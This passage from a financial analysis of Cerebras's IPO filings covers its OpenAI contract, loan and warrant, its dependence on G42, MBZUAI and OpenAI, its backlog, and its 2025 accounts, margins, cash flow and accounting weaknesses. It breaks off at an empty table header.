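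The leases also last longer than OpenAI's commitments. In March 2026 Cerebras signed a ten-year lease in Canada that it expects to cost about $2.2 billion. A customer that took that capacity on OpenAI's terms could leave after three or four years, and Cerebras would need another customer to cover the remaining six or more years of rent. OpenAI's reimbursement of data-centre costs helps only while OpenAI is a customer.

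### The $1 billion loan

OpenAI paid out the loan in January 2026 to speed up engineering, manufacturing and data centre expansion. The loan carries 6% interest, or about $60 million a year on the full amount. Cerebras starts repaying it in equal instalments over three years once it has delivered the last part of the first 250 megawatts. It can repay early without a penalty and must finish by the end of 2032.

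Cerebras can repay the loan with computing capacity, hardware or other services instead of cash, and OpenAI waives the interest on whatever Cerebras repays this way. If Cerebras repays the whole loan this way, it will work much like an interest-free advance payment, similar to the one G42 made in 2024.

OpenAI has a lender's protections if the deal goes badly. It can demand immediate repayment of the outstanding loan and interest if certain "trigger events" occur, or if the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI that it fails to put right. It can also tell the bank holding the money to stop following Cerebras's instructions, and then decide what happens to the funds.

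After a serious delay, Cerebras could therefore lose its largest contract and have to repay $1 billion in cash at the same time. Before the IPO this would have been a grave threat, since Cerebras ended 2025 with about $1.3 billion in cash and securities. The $5.42 billion it received from the IPO made a sudden repayment affordable, but losing the contract would still do far more damage.

### A warrant for 33 million shares

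In December 2025 Cerebras also gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers 33,445,026 non-voting shares at $0.00001 each, so OpenAI could buy all of them for $334.45. If it did, it would own about 13% of Cerebras, based on the share count after the IPO and excluding other warrants and employees' stock awards.

OpenAI can buy the shares only as they *vest*, or once it has met the conditions attached to them. The accounts value each share at $82.02, its estimated worth when Cerebras issued the warrant. The table compares this with the $185 a share that investors paid in the IPO.

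| Condition | Shares | Value at $82.02 | Value at $185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras receives the loan (met in January 2026) | 4,459,337 | $366 million | $825 million |
| Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, or OpenAI makes certain payments | 5,574,171 | $457 million | $1,031 million |
| Cerebras delivers capacity, up to 2 gigawatts | 23,411,518 | $1,920 million | $4,331 million |
| **Total** | **33,445,026** | **$2,743 million** | **$6,187 million** |

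The first shares made the loan much more expensive for Cerebras than the 6% interest alone. OpenAI received shares worth $366 million, by Cerebras's estimate, for lending $1 billion. It earned them before Cerebras had delivered any of the capacity.

For the second condition, Cerebras multiplies its number of shares by their average price over 30 days. It had about 219 million shares after the IPO, so the average price had to exceed roughly $183, just below the offer price. OpenAI stood to gain about $1 billion if the stock stayed slightly above the offer price. It could instead earn these shares through its payments to Cerebras, regardless of how the stock performed.

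The remaining 70% of the shares depend on deliveries. OpenAI gets all of them only if it uses every option and buys the full 2 gigawatts. If it stops buying, the warrant expires five business days after its last purchase commitment and payment obligation end. Otherwise it lasts until December 2035.

OpenAI can also require Cerebras to register the shares with the SEC, which would make them easier to sell. When the stock closed about 45% below the offer price on 11 November 2026, the full 33.4 million shares would have been worth about $3.4 billion.

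### Why the warrant reduces revenue

A company that gives shares to a customer as part of a sale must deduct their value from its revenue, unless it gets a separate product or service from the customer in exchange. Accountants treat the shares as a discount, just as a shop that sells a television for $1,000 and gives the buyer $100 back has $900 in revenue.

Cerebras values the shares on the day it grants the warrant and counts those that will probably vest. It then spreads the deduction over the contract in proportion to the revenue it earns. At the end of 2025, it counted the first two parts of the warrant and the delivery shares for the 750 megawatts, but not the shares for the optional capacity.

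Cerebras does not say in its accounts how many delivery shares belong to the first 750 megawatts. If the shares vest evenly with capacity, the number is about 8.8 million. Adding the first two parts brings the total to 18.8 million shares, worth $1.54 billion at $82.02 each. That is a discount of nearly 8% on a $20 billion contract, so Cerebras would report about $92 in revenue for every $100 OpenAI paid.

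The deduction does not reduce the cash that Cerebras collects, but other shareholders will own a smaller part of the company once OpenAI has its shares. The accounts may understate what those shareholders give up, because OpenAI's shares are still valued at $82.02 each when the stock is worth more. At the offer price, the 18.8 million shares were worth $3.5 billion, or 17% of the contract.

### The exclusivity clause

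The agreement also limits who else can buy from Cerebras. In its risk factors, Cerebras said that some contracts, including OpenAI's, restrict it from "supporting, collaborating with, and/or selling" certain products and services to named competitors of those customers. It warned that these restrictions could prevent it from doing business with leading AI companies and make it harder to find new revenue.

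Cerebras did not name the competitors in that warning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most obvious candidate because it competes with OpenAI for the same users, but the wording does not confirm that Cerebras is barred from selling to it.

Such a ban would be costly. Few companies need hundreds of megawatts of fast inference, and those that do are mostly OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic's customers already pay a premium for speed.

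The clause keeps some of OpenAI's rivals from using the same hardware to match its speed. This advantage will last only while Cerebras is well ahead of alternatives such as the Groq chips that Nvidia plans to sell. It is unclear whether the restriction covers a competitor that rents Cerebras machines through another company's cloud. Cerebras's preliminary agreement with AWS also has exclusivity terms, so Cerebras has to keep its promises to two large customers from conflicting.

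### Is the deal circular?

During the week of the IPO, The Information published an article headlined *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers*. OpenAI had put up only a loan that Cerebras had to repay, but at the opening price of $350, the shares OpenAI had already earned were worth $1.56 billion, and those in the second part of the warrant were worth another $1.95 billion.

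Critics call such deals circular because money and shares seem to circulate between the same companies. OpenAI lends Cerebras money to build computing capacity and then buys that capacity, while Cerebras gives OpenAI shares for being its customer. The contract also makes Cerebras more valuable to other investors, which raises the value of OpenAI's stake in Cerebras. OpenAI's promise to buy capacity did much to cause the jump in Cerebras's share price between its last two private funding rounds, and OpenAI profited from that jump.

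OpenAI is one of several business partners with a stake in Cerebras. Cerebras also issued warrants to G42 and promised one to AWS, and the landlord of the Canadian data centre bought $15 million of Cerebras shares when they signed the lease. Altman's personal investment raises a separate concern, because a contract that OpenAI signs with Cerebras can increase his wealth.

The shares OpenAI receives cover only a small part of what it owes Cerebras, so the deal is not a closed circle. OpenAI owes more than $20 billion in cash for the 750 megawatts, and the shares are worth perhaps 8% of that at the accounting value, or 17% at the IPO price. Most of the money has to come from OpenAI's customers and investors.

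OpenAI's loan to Cerebras is also safer than a loan from a supplier to its customer, because Cerebras has the money before it has delivered the capacity. During the dot-com boom, telecoms equipment makers lent customers the money to buy their products, which made sales look strong until the customers failed and the makers lost both the sales and the loans.

Supporters of such deals argue that shared ownership gives both sides a reason to make them work. Cerebras needs a customer that will adapt its models to an unusual chip, and OpenAI is more likely to do that if it owns part of the company. Most of the warrant depends on deliveries, so OpenAI gains more if the machines arrive and it keeps buying. OpenAI's interest in Cerebras also dates back to 2017, long before the warrant existed.

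This argument is strongest for the delivery shares. The first part of the warrant rewarded a loan, and the second could reward a high share price. Neither requires OpenAI to do anything for Cerebras's technology, and once OpenAI sells its shares, it no longer has a stake in the company's success. Cerebras said it believed the terms were comparable to those between unrelated parties, but this is hard to check because few suppliers have negotiated a contract so large relative to their size.

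The deal looks more like a large discount to an important customer than artificial demand. The discount was expensive because Cerebras gave it in shares that soon more than doubled in value. The bigger risk for investors is that both the contract and the share price depend on OpenAI's ability to pay.

### Can OpenAI pay?

Cerebras warned investors that its results depend on OpenAI's "ability or willingness" to perform the contract. Investors could verify little of this in May 2026, because OpenAI was a private company and did not publish accounts. If the deal is worth $20 billion and each tranche runs three or four years, the full 750 megawatts would cost OpenAI $5 billion to $7 billion a year, at least ten times Cerebras's 2025 revenue.

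OpenAI also has to pay other chip suppliers. The Decoder reported in January that OpenAI had a preliminary agreement with Nvidia for up to 10 gigawatts of chips, more than 13 times its commitment to Cerebras. OpenAI had also signed a deal for AMD chips and was developing its own with Broadcom. It could therefore replace Cerebras more easily than Cerebras could replace it. If money ran short, OpenAI would have to decide which suppliers to pay first.

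The contract gives Cerebras some protection. OpenAI cannot cancel just because it needs less capacity. If OpenAI broke the contract, Cerebras would not have to repay the loan immediately, so it would still have up to $1 billion of OpenAI's money, about 5% of the contract's value. Cerebras could offer the idle machines to other customers, but it would need to find billions of dollars of new business a year while still paying for the buildings.

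OpenAI was using the hardware by August 2026, when Cerebras was running GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of demand but weaker evidence that OpenAI could pay, because in late 2026 most of the bill was still to come. Cerebras expected to earn only about 15% of its contracted revenue by the end of 2027. Paying every bill until then would not show that OpenAI could afford the much larger payments due from 2028.

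## Who buys from Cerebras, and how far the customer base changed

OpenAI signed its contract in the last days of December 2025, too late to add noticeably to that year's revenue. The $510 million in sales that Cerebras reported in its second S-1 came from existing customers, and most of it came from Abu Dhabi.

### Two buyers in Abu Dhabi

G42 accounted for 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024 and 85% for the full year. Its share fell to 24% in 2025, but Cerebras still depended on one buyer for most of its revenue. 7wData reported that MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, accounted for 62%. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* put the two customers' combined share at about 86% and called the quality of the company's growth "fragile".

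The percentages give these approximate sums, in millions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 247 (85%) | 122 (24%) | 21 (11%) |
| MBZUAI | in "everyone else" | 316 (62%) | 122 (63%) |
| OpenAI | – | – | 17 (9%) |
| Everyone else | 44 (15%) | 71 (14%) | 33 (17%) |
| **Total** | **290** | **510** | **193** |

Revenue grew by about $220 million in 2025. The two Abu Dhabi buyers accounted for roughly $150 million to $190 million of the increase, depending on how much MBZUAI had already bought in 2024. Sales to everyone else grew by 60% or more, but from a very small base.

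The figures for early 2026 come from Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first quarterly report as a listed company, which identifies the two largest customers only as A and B. Customer A is almost certainly MBZUAI, which makes Customer B G42. Customer A owed 78% of the unpaid bills at the end of 2025, the same share as MBZUAI, and its purchases in the quarter the report covers come to within about $1 million of everything Cerebras billed in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

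In the same report, Cerebras classes A and B as related parties of each other. Under US accounting rules, this broadly means that one can control or strongly influence the other, or that a third party can control or strongly influence both. They were also linked commercially, since MBZUAI's $350 million order in 2024 counted towards G42's own commitment. An investor who worried about losing G42 in 2024 should therefore have worried in 2025 about losing both, probably at the same time and for the same reasons.

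MBZUAI quickly replaced G42 as Cerebras's largest customer in 2025. In the first quarter, G42 accounted for 64% of revenue and MBZUAI for 24%. Over the other nine months, the annual totals imply about 14% for G42 and 71% for MBZUAI. The university's purchases from January 2025 to March 2026 come to about $438 million, of which at least $88 million must have come from orders beyond its original one.

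Cerebras's regional revenue breakdown is a poor guide to how its customer base changed, because the company sorts customers by billing address. In the first quarter of 2025, it reported 75% of its revenue as American and only $24.6 million as coming from Europe, the Middle East and Africa. That was too little to include G42's $64 million, so G42's purchases must have counted as American. A year later the American share had dropped to 36%, mainly because MBZUAI, which Cerebras bills abroad, had replaced G42 as the largest buyer.

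In the final prospectus, Cerebras generally uses "customer" for the organisations that end up using its technology, but in the accounts the word means whoever receives the invoice. A business that rents time on Cerebras machines through another company's cloud can therefore appear in the prospectus as a customer without having its own line in the accounts. The invoices are the better measure of dependence, because if G42 stopped ordering machines, Cerebras would lose those sales no matter how many other organisations had been using the machines.

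### Unpaid bills and advance payments

At the end of 2024, G42 owed 91% of Cerebras's accounts receivable, the money customers owe for goods and services they have already received. A year later, MBZUAI owed 77.9%.

These percentages matter because a company usually records revenue when it delivers, which may be well before the customer pays. A supplier with hundreds of customers can plan for a few of them to pay late or dispute a bill, but a problem at one university could have delayed most of the money owed to Cerebras.

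The sum at risk was modest, however. Receivables totalled $50.4 million at the end of 2025, of which MBZUAI owed about $39 million, or roughly 45 days of its purchases that year. Cerebras then also held $354.5 million in customer deposits, paid before delivery, which was seven times what customers owed it. An end to orders from Abu Dhabi would have hurt the company far more than a missed payment.

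By the end of March 2026, the unpaid bills were spread more widely. MBZUAI owed 41% of the $62.6 million total, G42 13%, and an unnamed Customer C 32%, or about $20 million. Customer C accounted for less than 10% of revenue, and Cerebras lists customers separately only from 10%. OpenAI, which accounted for $16.9 million of Cerebras's revenue that quarter, fits that description, but a large new cloud customer might too.

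### The backlog

Cerebras's contracted future revenue differs sharply from its past sales. Its backlog was $24.6 billion at the end of 2025, 48 times that year's revenue. OpenAI's contract, which Cerebras values at more than $20 billion, makes up roughly four-fifths of the backlog or more. The share is uncertain because Cerebras may have treated OpenAI's warrant and its reimbursement of data-centre costs differently in the contract value and the backlog. On these figures, all other customers together had committed to less than $5 billion.

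Most of this revenue is years away. At the end of March 2026, when the backlog was $25.0 billion, Cerebras expected to earn it on this schedule:

| Period | Share of backlog | Approximate revenue |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 to March 2028 | 16% | $4.0 billion |
| April 2028 to March 2030 | 45% | $11.3 billion |
| After March 2030 | 39% | $9.8 billion |

Even the part of the backlog due by the end of 2027 is large for a company of this size. The prospectus estimated it at 15% of the total, or about $3.7 billion over two years. Analysts expected revenue of about $950 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* (Prior, 2026). Those forecasts add up to only about $250 million more than Cerebras already had under contract for those years at the end of 2025, so they assume that it delivers what it has sold but earns very little from new customers.

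The backlog reached $26.1 billion by the autumn, according to International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026). That is $1.1 billion more than in March. Cerebras also earned about $0.4 billion of revenue in the six months to September, and much of that would have come out of the backlog, so it probably added around $1.5 billion of new commitments. This would be an excellent half-year for a company with Cerebras's sales, but it equals about 7% of the OpenAI contract, and some of it may have come from OpenAI.

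### Amazon's term sheet

Amazon was the first large cloud company to agree to offer Cerebras's technology to its customers. In March 2026 the two companies signed a term sheet, a short outline of the deal's main points. Only parts of it were binding, and they left the rest for a definitive agreement. The term sheet includes lease and exclusivity terms and provides for Amazon to receive a warrant to buy 2,696,678 Cerebras shares at $100 each.

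This warrant is much less generous than OpenAI's, which gives OpenAI its shares for almost nothing. Amazon would have to pay $269.7 million for all of its shares, about 1.2% of the company, and would profit only if the stock was above $100, which was 12% more than investors had paid in the private round a few weeks earlier. Amazon's gain would have been about $229 million at the IPO price of $185 and about $14 million at $105.36, the closing price on 4 December 2026.

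Unless Amazon waived its rights, the exclusivity terms can't have been a lasting ban on working with other cloud companies. Cerebras later signed deals with Oracle and Microsoft, which compete directly with Amazon's cloud division, AWS. It also agreed to combine its machines with AMD and Nvidia chips that process prompts, the job Amazon's own Trainium chips do in the AWS design.

It is unclear whether a definitive agreement followed. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) lists Amazon among the customers with which Cerebras had "recently" signed deals, which could mean a final contract or the March document. In its second-quarter announcement, Cerebras (2026) wrote that it had "deepened" the partnership and expected its technology to reach Amazon Bedrock, the service through which AWS customers use AI models, in the first quarter of 2027.

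That would be about a year after the term sheet, so AWS had little effect on the customer figures in 2026. Once the service opens, its effect will depend on how many AWS customers choose the faster option. Cerebras will gain access to many businesses that already have an AWS account and would never have approached a chip start-up, though they may all appear as one customer in its accounts.

On 1 December 2026 Amazon introduced Trainium3SR, which Prior describes as a competing inference chip. AWS sells many companies' chips alongside its own, so the announcement doesn't mean it will drop Cerebras. But a cloud company with its own fast chip can bargain harder over price and has less reason to promise to buy large volumes.

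### Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller customers

On 12 November 2026, Cerebras announced with its third-quarter results that Microsoft had become a customer. It did not disclose the value of the contract or the amount of computing capacity. Feldman said the revenue should begin to appear in the first quarter of 2027. He also promised to give details that year, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026). The Russian report counts Microsoft as the company's third cloud giant customer, after AWS and Oracle.

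Wheatley thought the small rise in the backlog, from $25 billion in August to $26 billion at the end of the quarter, did little to answer concerns that the deals with the cloud companies were small. That is a fair point about Amazon and Oracle, but it probably does not apply to Microsoft. Feldman said Cerebras and Microsoft had signed about a month before the announcement, which means mid-October, after the quarter ended on 30 September. Microsoft's order should therefore first appear in the backlog at the end of December, which will give outsiders a rough idea of its size before Cerebras gives any details.

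Cerebras has also been signing smaller customers that pay for speed. In the second quarter of 2026 it sold cloud capacity to Cognition and Lovable, whose AI tools write software. These tools may call a model many times to finish one task, so delays add up. The security company CrowdStrike uses Cerebras to run language models that inspect business traffic as it passes through, which would be impractical if the models held the traffic up. Cerebras also named the payments company Block, the design software maker Figma, the research service AlphaSense and the drug maker GSK as customers.

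These customers are good evidence that demand for fast inference extends beyond OpenAI, but together they still buy little. Customers other than OpenAI and the two Abu Dhabi buyers spent about $33 million in the first quarter of 2026, nearly three times the $12 million of a year earlier. At that quarterly rate, they would spend around $134 million in a year, less than half of what MBZUAI spent in 2025.

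Nvidia is a partner of Cerebras but has not so far bought from it. On 1 December, Nvidia announced a multiyear collaboration in which its systems will share inference work with Cerebras's, much as Amazon's chips do in the AWS design (NVIDIA, 2026). This could make Cerebras's systems easier to sell to companies that already own Nvidia equipment, but it won't add to the backlog until one of them places an order.

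### One buyer or another

Before the IPO, Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, argued that Cerebras had offset its dependence on G42 by signing deals with MBZUAI, OpenAI and AWS. But MBZUAI should not count, because it is related to G42, and neither OpenAI nor AWS had yet brought in much revenue. Sacra also attributed 78% of 2025 revenue to MBZUAI, apparently confusing MBZUAI's share of receivables with its share of sales.

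TechInsights' *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) took the opposite view four days after Cerebras published its S-1. It praised the growth and new partnerships but said that customer concentration and geopolitics "remain unaddressed". That was right about sales through the end of 2025 but too harsh about the contracts, because the OpenAI agreement directly addressed the dependence on Abu Dhabi, though it also made Cerebras dependent on OpenAI.

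Cerebras became less dependent on G42 and MBZUAI in 2026. The two Abu Dhabi customers supplied 74% of revenue in the first quarter, down from 88% a year earlier. By the third quarter, according to Prior, OpenAI alone accounted for 34%, so G42 and MBZUAI can have supplied at most 66%. Their share was probably lower. If the smaller customers spent only as much as they had in the first quarter, G42 and MBZUAI supplied about half.

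Cerebras was also shifting from hardware to cloud services. Third-quarter revenue was $210.8 million, of which cloud and other services brought in $141.9 million and hardware $68.9 million, down from $96.8 million for hardware a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). OpenAI's 34% of revenue comes to about $72 million, or half of the cloud revenue. The other half, about $70 million, was some 80% more than Cerebras's entire cloud business had brought in during the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI was therefore not the only source of growth, though part of the other $70 million may have come from Abu Dhabi.

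The 34% may also understate OpenAI's importance, because the deduction from revenue for customers' warrants rose from $2.1 million in the first quarter to $36.4 million in the third. If all of it related to OpenAI, OpenAI's share before the deduction was about 44%. G42 also has a warrant, so the real figure is probably somewhat lower.

Cerebras also relied on an existing customer for computing capacity. According to Glancy Law, a law firm gathering details from investors who had bought the stock, Cerebras said in June that it was "temporarily renting" its own systems back from an existing customer for the rest of 2026, so that it would have capacity ready sooner for customers in its backlog. Cerebras did not name the customer, but G42, with its Condor Galaxy supercomputers, is the most likely one. If so, Cerebras was renting from its old main customer to help serve its new one, and its business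 with Abu Dhabi now included costs as well as sales.

On Thursday 3 December, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running nearly 20% below its target for the fourth quarter. Cerebras's shares fell almost 18% the next day, although the Nvidia collaboration had pushed them up earlier that week. One day's trading is weak evidence, but a fall of that size over a customer that provides a third of current revenue suggests that investors were thinking about the backlog. Prior put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year and said it had been roughly flat since September. Paying Cerebras $5 billion to $7 billion a year would take 10% to 14% of that.

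Oracle's shares fell more than 9% on the same news, because OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's backlog, according to an estimate by the rating agency S&P. This weakens the case that the cloud companies will make Cerebras safer. Oracle has its own contract with Cerebras, but if OpenAI cut its spending, Oracle might have less money for new hardware just when Cerebras needed to replace OpenAI's orders. Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, is not fully independent of it either. Smaller customers such as GSK and CrowdStrike would be less exposed to OpenAI's troubles.

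Which of the two accounts is right depends mostly on the period. Cerebras's customer base was more balanced in 2026 than ever before, because sales to OpenAI were rising while Abu Dhabi was still buying. That balance will be hard to keep. Cerebras expects the contracts it had in March 2026 to bring in about $5.6 billion a year from April 2028 to March 2030. If OpenAI accounts for four-fifths of that, it will pay about $4.5 billion a year. To keep OpenAI below half of its revenue, Cerebras would have to sell more than that to other customers each year, and $4.5 billion is nearly nine times its total sales in 2025.

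## What the 2025 accounts show

Cerebras reported a profit for 2025 after years of losses. Bloomberg put it at $87.9 million on the day the S-1 became public, while Cerebras (2026) reported net income of $237.8 million in the final prospectus. Both figures are correct, but they don't show how the business performed, because the profit came from an accounting gain and operations lost $145.9 million.

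### Why there are two profit figures

Before the IPO, most Cerebras shares were preferred shares, whose owners had a right to share in any profits the company paid out. US accounting rules therefore make a company divide its profit between preferred and common shareholders as if it had paid it all out, even if it has never paid a dividend. Over 2025, Cerebras had an average of 91.5 million preferred shares and 53.6 million common shares. The preferred shareholders' portion of the profit was 63%, or about $150 million, which left $87.9 million for common shareholders.

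The smaller figure is useful only for calculating earnings per common share, which came to $1.64. That number was out of date by the time the public could buy shares, because all the preferred shares became common shares at the IPO. Cerebras calculated that 2025 earnings would have been $0.48 a share with the larger number of shares and the pay costs that the listing would trigger.

Preferred shareholders do not have to bear losses, so the whole 2024 loss went to the common shareholders. The company's net loss that year was $481.6 million. The $484.8 million reported in the press also includes a $3.2 million adjustment for an issue of preferred shares. A headline that compares the $484.8 million loss with the $87.9 million profit is using the full result for 2024 but only 37% of the result for 2025.

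### From an operating loss to a profit

| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 290.3 | 510.0 |
| Cost of revenue | –167.5 | –310.9 |
| **Gross profit** | **122.7** | **199.1** |
| Research and development | –158.2 | –243.3 |
| Sales and marketing | –21.0 | –70.6 |
| General and administrative | –45.0 | –31.0 |
| **Operating loss** | **–101.4** | **–145.9** |
| Forward contract liability | –401.3 | +363.3 |
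| Interest and other income | +23.0 | +27.4 |
| Income tax | –1.9 | –7.1 |
| **Net result** | **–481.6** | **+237.8** |

The forward contract liability came from Cerebras's promise in May 2024 to sell G42 22,851,296 shares at $14.66 each, the purchase that CFIUS reviewed. Such a promise costs the seller more as the shares gain value. Accounting rules required Cerebras to record this potential cost as a liability and revalue it every quarter. Each increase counted as a loss, although no money left the company.

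Cerebras's shares did not yet trade, so the company estimated their value with a model that weighted several possible outcomes, including an IPO. The quarterly charges imply an estimate of about $16 a share at the end of June 2024 and $27 at the end of September, when Cerebras published its first S-1. By the end of December the estimate was $30.56. That was $15.90 a share more than G42 had to pay, or $363.3 million across 22,851,296 shares.

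The other $37.9 million of the 2024 charge came from an investor with the same kind of contract who bought the shares that September, when Cerebras valued them at $27.02 each. The investor was almost certainly Alpha Wave, since calculating the charge from its $45 million purchase that month gives the same amount.

G42 never bought the shares it had agreed to buy. CFIUS let the two companies withdraw their notice on 27 March 2025, but they did not complete the purchase by 15 April, after which either side could end the agreement. Cerebras no longer had to sell shares at a low price, so it removed the liability and recorded the $363.3 million as a gain. This produced a net profit of $309.5 million in the second quarter of 2025. Cerebras lost money in each of the other three quarters.

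The gain reversed most of the 2024 charge. Over the two years combined, Cerebras had a net loss of $243.8 million, close to its operating loss of $247.3 million. The forward contracts had a remaining cost of $37.9 million, which came from the discount on the shares that the other investor did buy.

Cerebras did not say why G42 let the purchase lapse. At the IPO price, the shares would have been worth $3.9 billion more than G42 had agreed to pay. G42 received warrants for 1.9 million shares in December 2025 and 1.7 million in April 2026, at one cent a share, and exercised both in full. The warrants may have been partial compensation for the lapsed purchase, but Cerebras accounts for them as customer warrants, which reduce revenue. It valued the December warrant at $152.4 million and began deducting that amount from revenue in 2026, so the warrant did not affect the 2025 result.

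### The loss without the gain

Cerebras also published an adjusted result, which leaves out the forward contracts and the cost of paying employees in shares. On this measure its loss grew from $21.8 million in 2024 to $75.7 million in 2025.

Leaving out the forward contracts is reasonable, because they have nothing to do with how well Cerebras sells machines or computing time. It is harder to justify leaving out share-based pay, since the company would probably have had to pay its staff more cash without it. If we remove only the forward contracts, the loss was $80.3 million in 2024 and $125.5 million in 2025.

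Even the larger figures leave out some employee pay. Cerebras had promised many employees shares that they would receive only if they stayed for a set time and the company went public or was sold. Under accounting rules, it could not record the cost of these shares until the listing or sale. By the end of 2025, employees had worked long enough to earn shares with an accounting cost of $150.5 million. Cerebras expected to record $370.9 million in the quarter of the IPO, including the cost of shares earned in 2026.

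The underlying loss grew because spending rose faster than gross profit. Gross profit increased by $76.3 million, but research and development alone cost $85.1 million more, mainly because Cerebras hired more people. Sales and marketing costs more than tripled as the company promoted its inference service. Administrative costs fell, but only because Cerebras spent less on lawyers and legal settlements.

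Cerebras's adjusted loss peaked at $40.5 million in the second quarter of 2025 and shrank to $9.6 million in the fourth, a better trend than the annual comparison suggests. However, the company had made small adjusted profits in the second and third quarters of 2024, so it was still doing worse at the end of 2025 than before it built up its cloud business.

### Hardware margins rose and cloud margins fell

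Tom's Hardware rightly called the reported profit misleading, but it also wrote that gross margin, or gross profit as a percentage of revenue, had improved from 12% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Most of that improvement came before 2024, when the margin was 42%. Cerebras publishes revenue and costs separately for hardware and for cloud and other services, which gives these margins:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 |
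|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 35% | 43% | 31% | 34% | 50% | 49% |
| Cloud and other services | 61% | 30% | 68% | 26% | 16% | 21% |
| Total | 42% | 39% | 42% | 31% | 41% | 41% |

In its discussion of margins, Cerebras did not explain why its hardware margin improved. The jump came in the third quarter, after MBZUAI had replaced G42 as the main buyer. Cerebras and G42 had also agreed in principle early in the year to abandon the prices promised in 2024. Higher prices may therefore explain the improvement, but lower production costs could too.

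The fall in the cloud margin is easier to explain. "Cloud and other services" includes software support and the operation of machines that customers own and house themselves, which needs little equipment from Cerebras. This work was a large part of the category in 2024 and helps explain the 61% margin. In 2025 Cerebras added the cost of its own data centres for inference. Between the first and fourth quarters, the category's quarterly revenue rose by $19.9 million and its quarterly costs by $30.0 million. Unless the older services became much less profitable, the new capacity cost more to run than it brought in.

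Renting out a machine costs more at first than selling it. Suppose Cerebras sells a machine for $1 million at its 2025 hardware margin of 43%. It records a gross profit of $430,000 on delivery, and the customer pays to house and power the machine. If Cerebras instead rents the machine out for $400,000 a year, it spends $570,000 to build it before the first payment arrives, then pays for space, power and staff. The rental may earn more over several years, but only if customers keep using the machine. Cerebras also noted in its risk factors that building machines for its own cloud takes resources away from machines it could sell.

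The low cloud margin in 2025 had more to do with the cost of running the service than with the cost of building the machines. The building cost is spread over a machine's useful life as depreciation. Depreciation in the cost of revenue rose by only $9.5 million that year, at most an eighth of the $76 million increase in cloud costs. Most of the rest went on running costs such as data-centre rent and staff, much of which Cerebras has to pay whether its machines are busy or idle.

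Cerebras's depreciation was set to rise further. Its property and equipment grew from $43.2 million to $437.4 million during 2025, and $163.5 million of the year-end total was still under construction and not yet being depreciated. The company warned investors that gross margin would be "significantly lower" in the near term. It cited the cost of opening cloud capacity quickly, the deductions for customers' warrants, and OpenAI's reimbursements, which add equally to revenue and costs. The cloud margin nevertheless recovered to 49% in the first quarter of 2026.

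### Customers had paid in advance

Cerebras's operations generated $452 million in cash in 2024, when the company reported its largest loss, and used $10 million in 2025, when it reported a profit. The forward contracts affected neither cash figure because they involved no operating cash.

Most of the change came from when customers paid. Customer deposits rose by $640.3 million in 2024, mainly because G42 and MBZUAI paid in advance. As Cerebras delivered machines in 2025, it could count these advance payments as revenue, but it had already received the cash, and deposits fell by $285.9 million.

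That difference alone would have reduced operating cash flow by $926 million, twice the actual fall. Other items partly offset it. In 2024 Cerebras spent $145 million building up its inventory, and customers' unpaid bills grew by $130.7 million. In 2025 it used up some of the inventory and collected many of the bills, which together improved cash flow by $150.3 million.

Over the two years, operations generated $441.9 million in cash. Customers' advance payments more than account for this, since deposits grew by $354.5 million and prepaid services by $147.7 million. Without those increases, operations would have used about $60 million. The advance payments let Cerebras expand without borrowing, but it still had to supply the machines and services customers had paid for.

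Operating cash flow also leaves out the money Cerebras spent on equipment for its own cloud. Purchases of property and equipment rose from $23.4 million in 2024 to $382.7 million in 2025. After these purchases, Cerebras generated $428.5 million in 2024 but used $392.8 million in 2025. The $1.1 billion private funding round in autumn 2025 covered the shortfall.

### Weak financial controls

Cerebras still had material weaknesses in its accounting when it went public, including the shortage of qualified staff it had disclosed in 2024. Its computer systems also lacked adequate controls over what each user could do. In particular, Cerebras did not sufficiently separate duties, a safeguard that stops one person from both making and approving the same entry.

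The staffing problem affected revenue, inventory and the records of employees' shares. In 2025 Cerebras added the accounting for data-centre assets to the affected areas, so the weaknesses had spread to the fastest-growing part of the business. These areas determine much of the gross margin, including its split between hardware and cloud. Cerebras said the weaknesses had not caused a material error in its accounts.

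BDO audited the 2024 accounts and KPMG audited the 2025 accounts. Each concluded that the statements it audited were fair in all material respects. Neither gave an opinion on the company's internal controls. Cerebras dismissed BDO in November 2025, five weeks after withdrawing its first S-1, and said the two had not disagreed over accounting.

BDO signed its audit report on the 2024 accounts on 18 September 2025, almost nine months after the year ended and 15 days before Cerebras withdrew. If no earlier audit met the SEC's requirements, Cerebras could not have updated its S-1 that spring or summer, even after CFIUS had finished. KPMG signed its report on the 2025 accounts on 31 March 2026, three months after the year ended.

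To fix the weaknesses, Cerebras was hiring accounting and finance staff and bringing in consultants with experience of public-company controls. It planned to separate duties, restrict access to its financial systems, control changes to the software, and require checks of important accounting entries. It gave no completion date. The new controls must work long enough to be tested before management can declare the weaknesses fixed. At the end of March 2026, management still judged the company's disclosure controls "not effective".

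As a newly listed company, Cerebras does not have to publish management's first annual assessment of its controls until its second annual report, which will cover 2027. Its auditor does not have to examine the controls while Cerebras remains an emerging growth company.

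## Which risks went away, which stayed and which were new

Cerebras listed its accounting weaknesses under "Risk Factors" in both prospectuses. US securities rules require this section, and companies tend to make it long because investors who lose money have a weaker legal case if the company warned them. The section fills 57 pages in the 2026 prospectus, but much of the text is standard, so its length is a poor guide to the danger. The changes between the two versions are more informative, especially where Cerebras had replaced a warning that something "may" happen with a statement that it "has" happened.

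| Risk | 2024 wording | 2026 wording | What changed in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
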